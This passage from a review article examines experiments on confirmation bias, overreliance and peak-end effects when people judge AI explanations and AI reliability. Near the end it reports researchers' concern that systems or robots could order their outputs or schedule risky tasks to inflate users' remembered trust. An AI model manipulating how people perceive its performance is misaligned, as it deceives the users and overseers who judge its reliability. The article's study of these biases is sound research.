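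People with charts lent less and were also slightly worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.58 with the AI's help, compared with 0.61 for the group without charts. Afterwards, they scored 0.52, compared with 0.55 for the other group.

The 62.7% figure for the third stage is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Bauer and colleagues report that group's accuracy as 57.2% for very competitive borrowers and 62.8% for the others. Since 38% of the pool was very competitive, the average should be about 60.7%, which would make the lasting loss about four points rather than six.

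### Property experts and SHAP values

In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants for their beliefs directly, rather than having to infer them from lending decisions as in the first. They used a German trade association to recruit 153 property experts, who had worked in the industry for an average of 13.8 years. The experts estimated asking prices per square metre for real flats that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and whether their district had a low, average or high share of Green Party voters.

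For four flats, each expert used sliders to show how many euros each of the three features added to or took off an average price of €9,600. The experts then priced eight more flats. One group did this without help, another saw an AI system's price predictions, and a third saw the predictions with SHAP values for the three features. Everyone then repeated the slider task for the original four flats. As in the first experiment, nobody received feedback.

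The researchers treated each new belief as a mixture of the old belief and the explanation:

new belief = *a* × old belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

The expert ignores the explanation if *a* is 1 and adopts it completely if *a* is 0. Suppose an expert thinks that a high Green vote adds €200, sees a SHAP value of €650 and revises the estimate to €350. The expert has moved €150 across a gap of €450, so the explanation has a weight of one third.

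The researchers estimated the two weights separately, so they need not add up to 1. The experts who saw SHAP values put about 0.25 less weight on their old beliefs than the other groups did, and about 0.25 more on the explanations. On average, they moved each slider by €299 between the two rounds. The other groups moved theirs by about €166, so some of the movement came from people not giving the same answer twice. Predictions without explanations had no detectable effect on beliefs, as in the first experiment.

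To test for confirmation bias, Bauer and colleagues looked only at the experts who saw SHAP values. They counted an explanation as agreeing with a belief if both had the same sign, for example if the expert thought that a balcony raised the price and the SHAP value for the balcony was positive. The two agreed in about half of the cases. They then compared how much weight experts gave to explanations that agreed with their beliefs and to explanations that conflicted with them.

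| Beliefs | Weight on a conflicting explanation | Weight on an agreeing explanation | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.303 | 0.469 | 0.166 (0.059) |
| Less confident (below 4 on a scale of 1 to 5) | 0.344 | 0.451 | 0.107 (0.077) |
| Confident (4 or 5) | 0.145 | 0.446 | 0.301 (0.094) |

For flats in districts with many Green voters, the SHAP value was about +€652. With these weights, it would raise the average expert's estimate by about €306 if the expert already associated Green voters with higher prices, and by €198 if the expert believed the opposite. For confident beliefs, the figures are €291 and €95. Experts did learn from explanations that contradicted their beliefs, but less than from explanations that confirmed them.

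### How much of this is bias

The overall difference of 0.166 is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the estimate comes from only 59 experts, who gave twelve beliefs each. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the standard errors may be too small.

The evidence that confidence made the bias worse is weaker. The difference is significant for confident beliefs (0.301, standard error 0.094) and not for the others (0.107, standard error 0.077), and Bauer and colleagues conclude that the less confident beliefs changed in line with Bayes' rule. But they did not test the two groups against each other. If the groups are independent, the gap of 0.194 between the two differences has a standard error of about 0.12. The gap is then about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in nine.

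Defining agreement as having the same sign is also crude. An expert who thinks a balcony adds €50 counts as agreeing with a SHAP value of €600, while one who thinks it takes off €50 counts as conflicting with it, although the two experts hold almost the same view. The researchers also tried a stricter definition, in which the explanation had to be closer to the expert's belief than zero was, and they report that their main findings held.

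Memory could produce a similar pattern. Some experts may have remembered that they thought balconies raised prices but forgotten by how much. Their second answers would then tend to have the same sign as their first, whatever the SHAP values were. The formula assumes that an old belief carries over in proportion to its size, so it could count some of this effect as extra learning from agreeing explanations. The groups that saw no explanations would be a useful check, because any asymmetry in their answers could not have come from SHAP values. The main article makes the comparison only for the group that saw explanations.

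A more basic problem is that the study randomized who saw explanations but not whose beliefs the explanations matched. Experts who already agreed with the AI may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how well they knew Frankfurt. A cleaner test would randomly assign each expert an explanation that either supports or contradicts their belief.

Bauer and colleagues also argue, citing Rabin and Schrag, that people who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with them. This is true if people know how reliable the source is, as they do in Rabin and Schrag's model. The property experts were told that the AI could account for over 70% of the variation in prices, but they had no way to check the SHAP values, so they did not know how reliable the explanations were. As the loan officer example showed, someone who is unsure of a source can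 reasonably trust it less when it contradicts them.

Reasonable doubt would also affect confident people more. If the loan officer had been 95% sure of a default instead of 80%, the chance that the system was good would have been 63% after agreement and 22% after disagreement, a wider gap than the earlier 60% and 34%. Confident experts may discount contrary explanations more, but both confirmation bias and Bayes' rule predict that they would.

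The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that agreement and learning go together, but much weaker evidence that the experts were being irrational. To show irrationality, researchers would need to know how much each expert should have trusted the explanations. The questionnaire asked the experts how accurate they thought the explanations were, and their answers could help to separate the two accounts.

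### Carrying a belief to another city

At the end, each expert priced one flat in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The AI had learned nothing about Chemnitz, and nobody had its help for this task. These were the average estimates per square metre:

| Group | District with few Green voters | District with many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No help | €4,752 | €5,231 |
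| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and SHAP values | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen SHAP values priced the second kind of flat almost €3,000 higher than the first, a larger difference than the €1,265 or so that the SHAP values had shown them in Frankfurt and Cologne. The effect came mainly from the experts who had changed their minds most about Green voters.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Each expert priced only one flat, so each average probably comes from about 15 to 20 people. For districts with many Green voters, the difference between the groups is not significant at the 5% level. The experts who had seen SHAP values were not significantly less accurate about Chemnitz either. The result is worrying because these experts applied a pattern from one market to another without any evidence that it held there. A loan officer could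 similarly learn from one bank's charts that debt matters most, then apply that rule to business loans.

### What later studies add

No direct replication of either experiment seems to have appeared. The closest extension is a pair of experiments by largely the same team (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025), in which experts made repeated predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Some experts first saw an explanation of how the AI made its predictions in general. They became better at judging their own ability at the task, and they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident.

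A contradictory explanation can therefore help people, at least in how they see their own ability. This is compatible with the 2023 results, since an expert can become less sure of their own judgement without adopting the AI's view. The type of explanation may also matter. The LIME and SHAP values in the 2023 experiments described one case at a time, and Bauer and colleagues had suggested that an overview of the whole system would give people less opportunity to pick out the parts that fit what they already believe.

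Adding more explanations of individual cases may not help. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a study of people using a dashboard with several kinds of chart. One participant wrongly used an ICE plot, which shows how a prediction would change if one input changed, to rank the inputs by importance, and then took a feature-attribution chart as confirmation of the ranking. Another could not make sense of the feature-attribution chart and went back to relying on the ICE plot alone. These observations show that a person can form a belief from the first chart and use it to filter the rest, even without a prior opinion, but because they are of individuals, they do not show how common the habit is.

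Feedback might do more to reduce the asymmetry. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), a psychology study that did not involve AI, found that people at first favoured information from their own political side. With feedback, they overcame this and learned to trust credible sources from either side, although they learned less well when the sources' reliability was more uncertain. Neither of the 2023 experiments gave people feedback as they went along, so the asymmetry might be smaller in jobs where people soon learn the right answer.

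## Experiments on rating explanations and catching wrong answers

Bauer and colleagues had to measure people's beliefs before and after the explanations. In most experiments, participants, usually paid raters, only see an AI system's answer with an explanation, then rate the explanation or decide whether the answer is right. Researchers usually know the right answers, so they can measure overreliance by counting how often participants accept wrong ones. Ratings are harder to interpret because no explanation has a correct score.

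### History: tests that prior knowledge could pass

Researchers can test an explanation by asking people to predict the system's answer. If the explanation has helped them understand the system, they should predict well. But when the system is usually right, people can also predict well by ignoring the explanation and answering the question themselves. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) argued that belief bias could therefore mislead researchers about which explanation methods work best.

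In the first experiment, 123 crowd workers read short Wikipedia passages and picked out the words they expected a system to give as its answer to a question, then saw its actual answer. One system was a good reading model that got about 75% of the questions right. The researchers had trained the other to find the last word of the question in the passage and give that word as its answer, and it was right about 15% of the time. Some passages contained a distractor sentence of a kind that fools models but not people.

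Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the most influential words highlighted by one of two methods. The "gradients" method measures how much the answer would shift if each word's numerical representation changed very slightly. "Integrated gradients" adds up these measurements as the passage goes from blank to complete. The table shows how often people predicted the system's answer.

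| System and passages | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, with distractors | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Silly rule, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Silly rule, with distractors | 12% | 72% | 63% |

A researcher who ran only the usual test (first row) would choose integrated gradients. With the silly rule, where knowing the right answer helped little, plain gradients did about ten points better. People without explanations never worked out the rule. On ordinary passages they picked the true answer 48% of the time, three times as often as they picked the system's answer.

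In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and tried to choose the better model. They chose the good model over the silly rule 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. They chose it over a mediocre model 85% of the time with gradients and 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing.

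The experiments show that the ranking of explanation methods can depend on whether prior knowledge is enough to do the task. They are weaker evidence that belief bias was the cause, since nobody measured the participants' beliefs. In half of the comments on integrated gradients in the harder comparison, people complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open the possibility that those highlights were more faithful. If so, the method did badly because the model used words that people thought it shouldn't.

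### History: ratings that favoured the worse explanation

An earlier paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), tested whether people do better with the explanations they like. Participants judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each plate and was wrong about six. It explained half of its recommendations by listing the ingredients it had recognised, and each of the others by showing four plates it classed as similar.

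Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 65% trusted the AI that listed ingredients more than the one that showed similar plates, and 68% found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar plates. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the mistake was easy to see in the four pictures. When the AI was right, both kinds of explanation worked about equally well.

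Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results. Preferences depended on the task. When 183 other people predicted the AI's decisions instead of making their own, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates.

The explanations were still useful. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% when it also gave explanations. But their ratings didn't show which kind of explanation best helped them catch errors.

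Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found a similar mismatch between how helpful people rated explanations and how well they judged answers. They gave 136 people eight questions about short passages, each with an answer that supposedly came from an AI. Half of the answers were wrong. People accepted 515 of the 544 right answers and caught 283 of the 544 wrong ones. They were split into nine groups, which saw highlighted words, written explanations or no explanation. The group that saw highlights made with integrated gradients scored highest, with 97 of 120 judgements correct, even though those highlights got the lowest ratings for helpfulness. A group with no explanations got 95 of 120 right. The differences among the nine groups' scores were within chance, but with only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest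 difference.

People who trusted the AI more also tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38). Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so suspicion helped more than it would have with a more accurate system. Participants rated their trust at the end, when someone who had caught four wrong answers had good reason to distrust the AI. Catching errors may therefore have lowered trust, rather than low trust helping people catch errors.

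Pafla and colleagues suggested that highlighted words encourage "explanation confirmation bias", in which people compare an explanation with the one they expected and rate it highly if the two match. This is close to belief bias, except that the belief is about which words should matter, not whether the answer is true. They admitted to showing the bias themselves when they reviewed the study's machine-made highlights before it began. They thought well of highlights that picked out the words they would have chosen, and were "disappointed and frustrated" by the others.

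Their evidence that participants did the same is indirect, because participants were not asked beforehand which words they would have highlighted. Participants rated highlights made by people above those from integrated gradients, but only when the answer was right, which suggests that they agreed about which words should stand out. Researchers can guard against the bias in their own work by running an explanation method on a model with randomised weights and checking whether the results still look sensible.

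### Arguments for right and wrong answers

In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated possible answers to 100 common-sense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers used one right and one wrong answer to each question and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer. For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the argument against "bedroom" was that many people share one.

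Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it and five with both, for a total of 3,000 ratings. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. The researchers also had 17 language models rate the same answers. The table shows how the average rating changed, first for questions about social situations and then for general knowledge questions.

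| What the judge read | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for a wrong answer | +0.47, +0.45 | +0.88, +1.03 | +0.82, +0.92 |
| Argument for a right answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.26, +0.25 | +0.42, +0.31 |
| Argument against a wrong answer | −0.49, −0.45 | −0.74, −0.76 | −0.45, −0.47 |
| Argument against a right answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −1.70, −1.74 | −1.09, −1.21 |
| Both arguments, wrong answer | +0.05, −0.17 | +0.16, +0.25 | +0.22, +0.30 |
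| Both arguments, right answer | −0.75, −0.65 | −0.60, −0.54 | −0.32, −0.36 |

GPT-4o wrote an argument for every answer, so having an argument was no evidence that an answer was right. People still moved their ratings by about half a point towards wrong answers. On the social questions, right answers averaged about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones without arguments, but wrong answers with a supporting argument averaged slightly higher (2.81) than right answers with an opposing one (2.72).

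Oddly, arguments for right answers made people rate those answers lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that this is because speakers don't usually argue for something obvious, so readers who see an obvious answer called "plausible" in an argument may take it to mean merely plausible. The AI judges instead rated right answers higher with the arguments.

The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not test it directly. Different people had rated the answers without arguments, on an earlier occasion. If the later raters used the ends of the scale less, ratings would fall for right answers and rise for wrong ones, regardless of the arguments. A comparison within the new ratings avoids this problem. Answers with a supporting argument scored between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher than the same answers with an opposing one, so the arguments did sway people, but it is less certain that they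 caused the drop for right answers.

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, but in this experiment the AI judges were about twice as susceptible as people to arguments for wrong answers. The OpenAI models may also have favoured GPT-4o's writing, but the other models were almost as easily swayed.

### Explanations that people barely read

Palta and colleagues showed their raters the arguments directly. People using a working decision aid can skip the explanation, and many do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations, but found that they had wrongly assumed people would read them.

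The 283 participants looked at the records of 15 Portuguese university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. The suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group got no explanation of the suggestion, and the other groups each got one type, which was highlighting on the student's data, a bar chart or a written text.

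In the second round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation.

The 87% figure probably exaggerates the problem. The instruction came with the easiest student, for whom everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read on. The researchers also concede that they hid the instruction too well. People who answered quickly were not obviously careless. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty, presumably because difficult cases take longer.

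People spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them, which is the most relevant finding for confirmation bias. They changed their choice in only 0.68% of these cases. Spending less time saves effort, because a matching second opinion seems to need less checking. But when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, the reviewer is least likely to read the explanation that might reveal it.

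When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its suggestion 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Written explanations made people switch more often but didn't help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, those who read the text switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. For participants with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory. The text and bar charts also came from a different AI system than the highlighting, so the format may not explain all of the difference between groups.

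Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help. Participants would have done about as well by following every suggestion without thinking.

### An AI that agrees or disagrees with a self-diagnosis

In most studies, whether the AI agrees with someone depends on the person's own view and the AI's output. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by randomising whether the AI agreed with participants. This is close to the test missing from the experiment with property experts.

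Most of the 81 participants came through the researchers' personal networks, but 16 were recruited at an event and paid with a slice of pizza. For each of eight descriptions of symptoms, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded "AI" recommend a diagnosis in two or three sentences and decided again. The AI confirmed their first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four.

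| After the AI's recommendation | AI confirmed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that the 45.7% looks like deference to the machine. They see confirmation bias mainly in the confidence ratings, because agreement raised confidence by almost a point while disagreement barely lowered it. They argue that someone who gave equal weight to both would have lost about as much confidence from disagreement as they gained from agreement.

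The −0.09 figure does not show this, because it combines confidence in two different diagnoses. People who kept their diagnosis after being contradicted lost 0.36 points of confidence in it (176 cases). People who switched were 0.24 points more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (148 cases). Nobody recorded how much confidence the switchers lost in their original diagnosis, but it was presumably a lot, since they abandoned it. If they lost more than about 1.7 points on average, contradiction lowered confidence in the original diagnosis by more than confirmation raised it.

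Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also checked the cases in which people kept their diagnosis, and the gap between confirmation and contradiction was still about one point. But this check excludes the people whom the contradiction affected most. Longer decision times are also inconclusive, because anyone would need more time to weigh two conflicting diagnoses than to approve one.

The experiment shows that agreement makes people more confident and that disagreement often changes their minds. It doesn't show that participants gave too little weight to disagreement. It also doesn't show how often they were misled, because the researchers, who were not doctors, did not judge which diagnoses were correct.

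The study was mainly about voices. Participants heard a human-like voice, with breaths and hesitations, in half the cases and a flat, machine-like one in the other half. They found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but it had no detectable effect on their diagnoses, confidence or decision times.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 150 people in Spain. They read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI rated it as either high or low, without reasons. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third.

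Everyone judged each case twice. One group gave its own judgement, saw the AI's assessment, and then confirmed or changed its judgement. The other group did these steps in the opposite order. The table shows how many people were right about the third defendant.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision with the AI's assessment on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

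The 66.2% in the first row is how well people who judged first did before they saw the wrong answer. Once they saw it, most of their advantage disappeared, and the remaining nine-point difference could be due to chance.

Only 10 of the 74 people who judged the case first and 15 of the 76 who saw the AI's assessment first accepted that assessment outright. Most of those who got the case wrong had chosen "medium", which the researchers counted as an error because the witnesses pointed clearly one way. Moving to the middle is a reasonable response to disagreement from a source of unknown quality, but it can do harm if the reviewer's first judgement was right.

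Judging first also had a disadvantage. In the two cases where the AI was right, only 35.1% of the people who judged first got both right on their own, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. Judging first no longer had a detectable harm, but it had no detectable benefit to the final decision either. The AI's on-screen assessment was wrong in three cases. Of the participants who judged first, 31.3% got all three right, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI's assessment first. Given the sample size, the true effect of judging first could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points worse to about 13 points better.

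Recording a first judgement may make people less deferential to the AI, but it might also make them stubborn by giving them a position to defend. Everyone in Spillner and colleagues' analysis had judged first, and those who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it later. When the AI was right and participants were wrong, they rejected its suggestion about half the time.

Even if judging first does not improve the decision, it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the AI influenced them. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide first, using the AI as a second opinion, and sending disagreements to another person or a committee.

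### Prompts that force reflection

Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt a quick decision and make people think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 crowd workers, who had to find the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate to a meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less.

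In one version, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button. In another, they had to decide before seeing them and could then revise their decision. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. One group had no AI, and the remaining groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, some with a note when the AI was uncertain.

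Taken together, the three forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least liked. The forcing designs helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking (psychologists call this "need for cognition"), who probably needed the help less.

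This seems to conflict with the results for judging first in the guilt experiments. One possible reason is that the meal planners got an explanation they could check against the photograph, while the people judging defendants saw only "high" or "low". Forcing people to stop and think may do little if they have no new information to consider. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested this directly.

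Forcing designs don't always work, even when the stakes are higher. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can make people perform worse.

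*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings, which are less intrusive, led non-experts to adopt less of an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. The study found no sign that the effect depended on whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or missed cases, though participants may not have cared about the difference as much as a doctor would.

Another option is to make explanations easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. That may be why the pictures of similar plates helped people catch errors, because they could see at a glance that churros were not sweet potato fries.

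## Experiments on the order of errors and the peak-end rule

In the experiments so far, people mostly judged one answer or explanation at a time. At work, people also have to give an overall verdict on a system they have used for weeks. A loan officer who tells a manager that the explanations are "usually good" is summarising dozens of cases from memory. The simplest version of the peak-end rule predicts such verdicts from two ratings:

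remembered rating = (rating of the most intense moment + rating of the last moment) ÷ 2

The other moments have no effect, and neither does the length of the experience.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) describes an earlier study in which people read a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else at five-minute intervals, and judged how bad the whole experience had been. They judged 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort to the same experience. The peak-end rule predicts this because it averages the worst and final ratings, which gives (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6 for the longer series and (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8 for the shorter one. Across all the series, this average accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements.

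This example shows that people don't add up the discomfort. It doesn't show that they ignore the middle, because the plain average also falls, from 5 to 4.75.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested the peak-end rule on real pain. Thirty-two students held one hand in water at 14°C for a minute. They did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose by about one degree. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 students chose the longer one. Of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly eased at the end of the longer trial, 17 chose to repeat it. Of the other 11, five chose the longer trial and six chose the shorter one.

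The students had reported their discomfort throughout by turning a dial, which might have drawn their attention to the worst and last moments. But in a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 people still chose the longer trial.

Donald Redelmeier, a doctor who worked with Kahneman, found a similar pattern among colonoscopy patients, who rated their pain every minute. Their worst and final ratings predicted how they remembered the procedure right afterwards and a month later. The length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, made no significant difference to their memory of it.

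*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients that changed only the ending of the procedure. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which is uncomfortable but less painful than what comes before. These patients remembered the procedure more favourably, although the extra time could not have made its worst moment less painful.

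The end of an experience may affect people's judgement of it more if they believe that it is final. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe another experiment, in which people talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Some expected never to continue the conversation, and their view of the whole relationship closely matched how they had felt in the last session. The two did not match among those who expected to continue another day. If this also applies to AI systems, an officer who will use the system again on Monday may give Friday's last explanation less weight than a participant who knows that the experiment is over.

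### How well the rule predicts

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 estimates of how closely the peak and end of an experience match people's later verdicts on it. The average correlation was 0.58, so the peak-end rule accounts for about a third of the variation in verdicts. The rule predicted verdicts better than the first or least intense moment did, and the length of the experience had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted verdicts about as well as the rule did.

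These findings are compatible because the two measures usually go together. A week with a dreadful worst day and a bad last day tends to have a poor average too, so a correlation can't show whether people rely on the peak and end or on something closer to the average.

The peak-end rule matters most when its prediction differs from the average, as it did for the loan officer's ten explanations, which averaged 6 but had a peak-end prediction of 2. Experiments can create such a gap by showing all participants the same events in different orders, which changes the ending but not the average.

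### Six robot videos in three orders

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024), in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, varied the order in which people saw a robot arm succeed and fail at fetching parts for a flat-pack table. All 53 participants watched the same six videos. The robot delivered every part in two of them, some parts in another two, and nothing in the last two. One group saw the failures first and the successes last, another saw the reverse order, and the third saw the failures in the middle, with a success at each end.

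After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the robot had performed that task competently. At the end, they played a short memory game and then rated how competent the robot had been overall. The peak-end predictions in the table are calculated by assuming that a success is worth 7 and a failure 1, and that a failure is the most intense moment.

| When the failures came | Average of the ratings after each video | Remembered competence | Peak-end prediction |
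|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 3.44 | 4 |
| In the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 | 4 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.18 | 1 |

The averages in the first column are too close to distinguish statistically, so the order did not noticeably change how people judged each video. But people who saw the failures last remembered the robot as much less competent. Answers to a longer set of seven questions about competence followed the same pattern (2.93, 2.88 and 2.01). With about 18 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

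The peak-end rule correctly predicts which group gave the low score, but it predicts a gap of 3 points and the actual gap was about 1.3. A simple recency effect predicts the same group, because two of the orders ended with a success and one with a failure. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, since every order contains the same worst moment.

To separate recency from the peak-end rule, researchers would have to change the worst moment while keeping the average and the ending the same. For example, one group could see performances scored 4-4-4-4-4-4 and another could see 5-5-1-5-4-4. Both series average 4 and end on 4. If only recency mattered, both groups would give the same overall rating. Under the peak-end rule, which here averages the worst moment and the ending, the first group would give a 4 and the second a 2.5.

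The results hint that the peak mattered. People who saw the robot finish with two successes did not remember it as better than average (3.44 against 3.46), as they should have if they had taken the average and then leaned towards the ending. Perhaps the memory of the failures cancelled out the good ending. But people may also have been stricter in the final rating, because a robot that completes only two tasks out of six is not very competent overall, even if its average score is middling.

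Luebbers and colleagues also asked how much people trusted the robot, and the scores followed the same pattern (3.68, 3.65 and 2.59). The trust scores are weaker evidence of a mistake, because trust is partly about the future. A machine that works at first and then fails may be breaking down, so it would be sensible to trust it less than one that has improved. The competence question is a better test because it covered only what the robot had done.

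### One mistake in fourteen images

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied when an error occurred and how severe it was. Their 364 participants played either a military operator looking for threats or a moderator protecting teenagers on social media. They saw 14 images, each labelled by an AI classifier, said whether they agreed with each label, and then learned the right answer. For most groups, the classifier made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. A separate group of 117 people had rated how severe the possible mistakes were.

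The mistake came first, last or at a random point in between, and some groups saw no mistake at all. These were the average trust ratings at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A mild error made almost no difference to trust, wherever it came. (The article's text gives 3.35 for a mild final error.) A severe error reduced trust, and seems to have reduced it most when it came at the end. The two groups in the last column saw no errors, so the gap of 0.14 between them gives an idea of how much these averages can differ for other reasons.

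The evidence that timing matters is weaker than the table suggests. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Freel and colleagues found five significant differences between pairs of groups. All five were in the military setting, between a group that saw a severe final error and one that saw either a mild error or no error. None of the five was between groups that saw a severe error at the end and at another point, the comparison that would isolate timing.

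Across both settings, trust was 0.26 lower when the severe error came last than when it came first. If each group had about 45 people, that difference is roughly 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When Freel and colleagues excluded the groups that saw no errors, timing still had a significant effect overall (p = 0.047). The evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors than for mild ones weakened to p = 0.08, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 8% of the time.

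The experiment does not establish that the military setting made people more sensitive to timing, either. In the social media setting, a severe final error also lowered trust by an estimated 0.55 points compared with no error, but the difference was not significant. A direct test found no evidence that the pattern differed between the settings (p = 0.58).

The experiment is more informative about the peak than the robot videos are. When the error came first or at a random point, the last image was always classified correctly, so people had the same kind of ending whether the error was severe or mild. Trust was still about 0.24 lower after a severe error, or roughly 2.5 standard errors. That fits the peak-end rule, but a severe error also makes the plain average worse. It is also reasonable to hold a dangerous mistake against an otherwise accurate classifier. One participant wrote, "It 'only'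 made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Both teams point out that developers could exploit recency. Freel and colleagues worry about systems that save accurate answers for last. Luebbers and colleagues suggest that a robot could avoid risky tasks at the beginning and end of a session, or schedule them there when people trust it too much. A company demonstrating explanations to a bank could likewise finish with its best one.

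### Runs of errors and chatbot conversations

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied runs of consecutive errors. Participants used an automatic system to solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The system made a run of errors early, in the middle, late or not at all, but its overall reliability was the same in each case. Participants trusted the system less after a late run than when there was no run, and Wang and colleagues conclude that trust follows the peak-end rule.

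That comparison shows only that a late run of errors does more harm than the same number of scattered errors. An early run might do as much harm. A run could also be a peak, since four failures in a row feel worse than four separate ones, but then the "moment" in the rule is a whole stretch of the task. The rule does not specify how long a moment is, so researchers have some freedom to choose the length that fits their results.

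Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found signs of a recency effect in chatbot ratings. Paid raters marked each of a chatbot's six replies as good or not in several respects, then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how much each reply contributed to the final score, and later replies generally counted for more.

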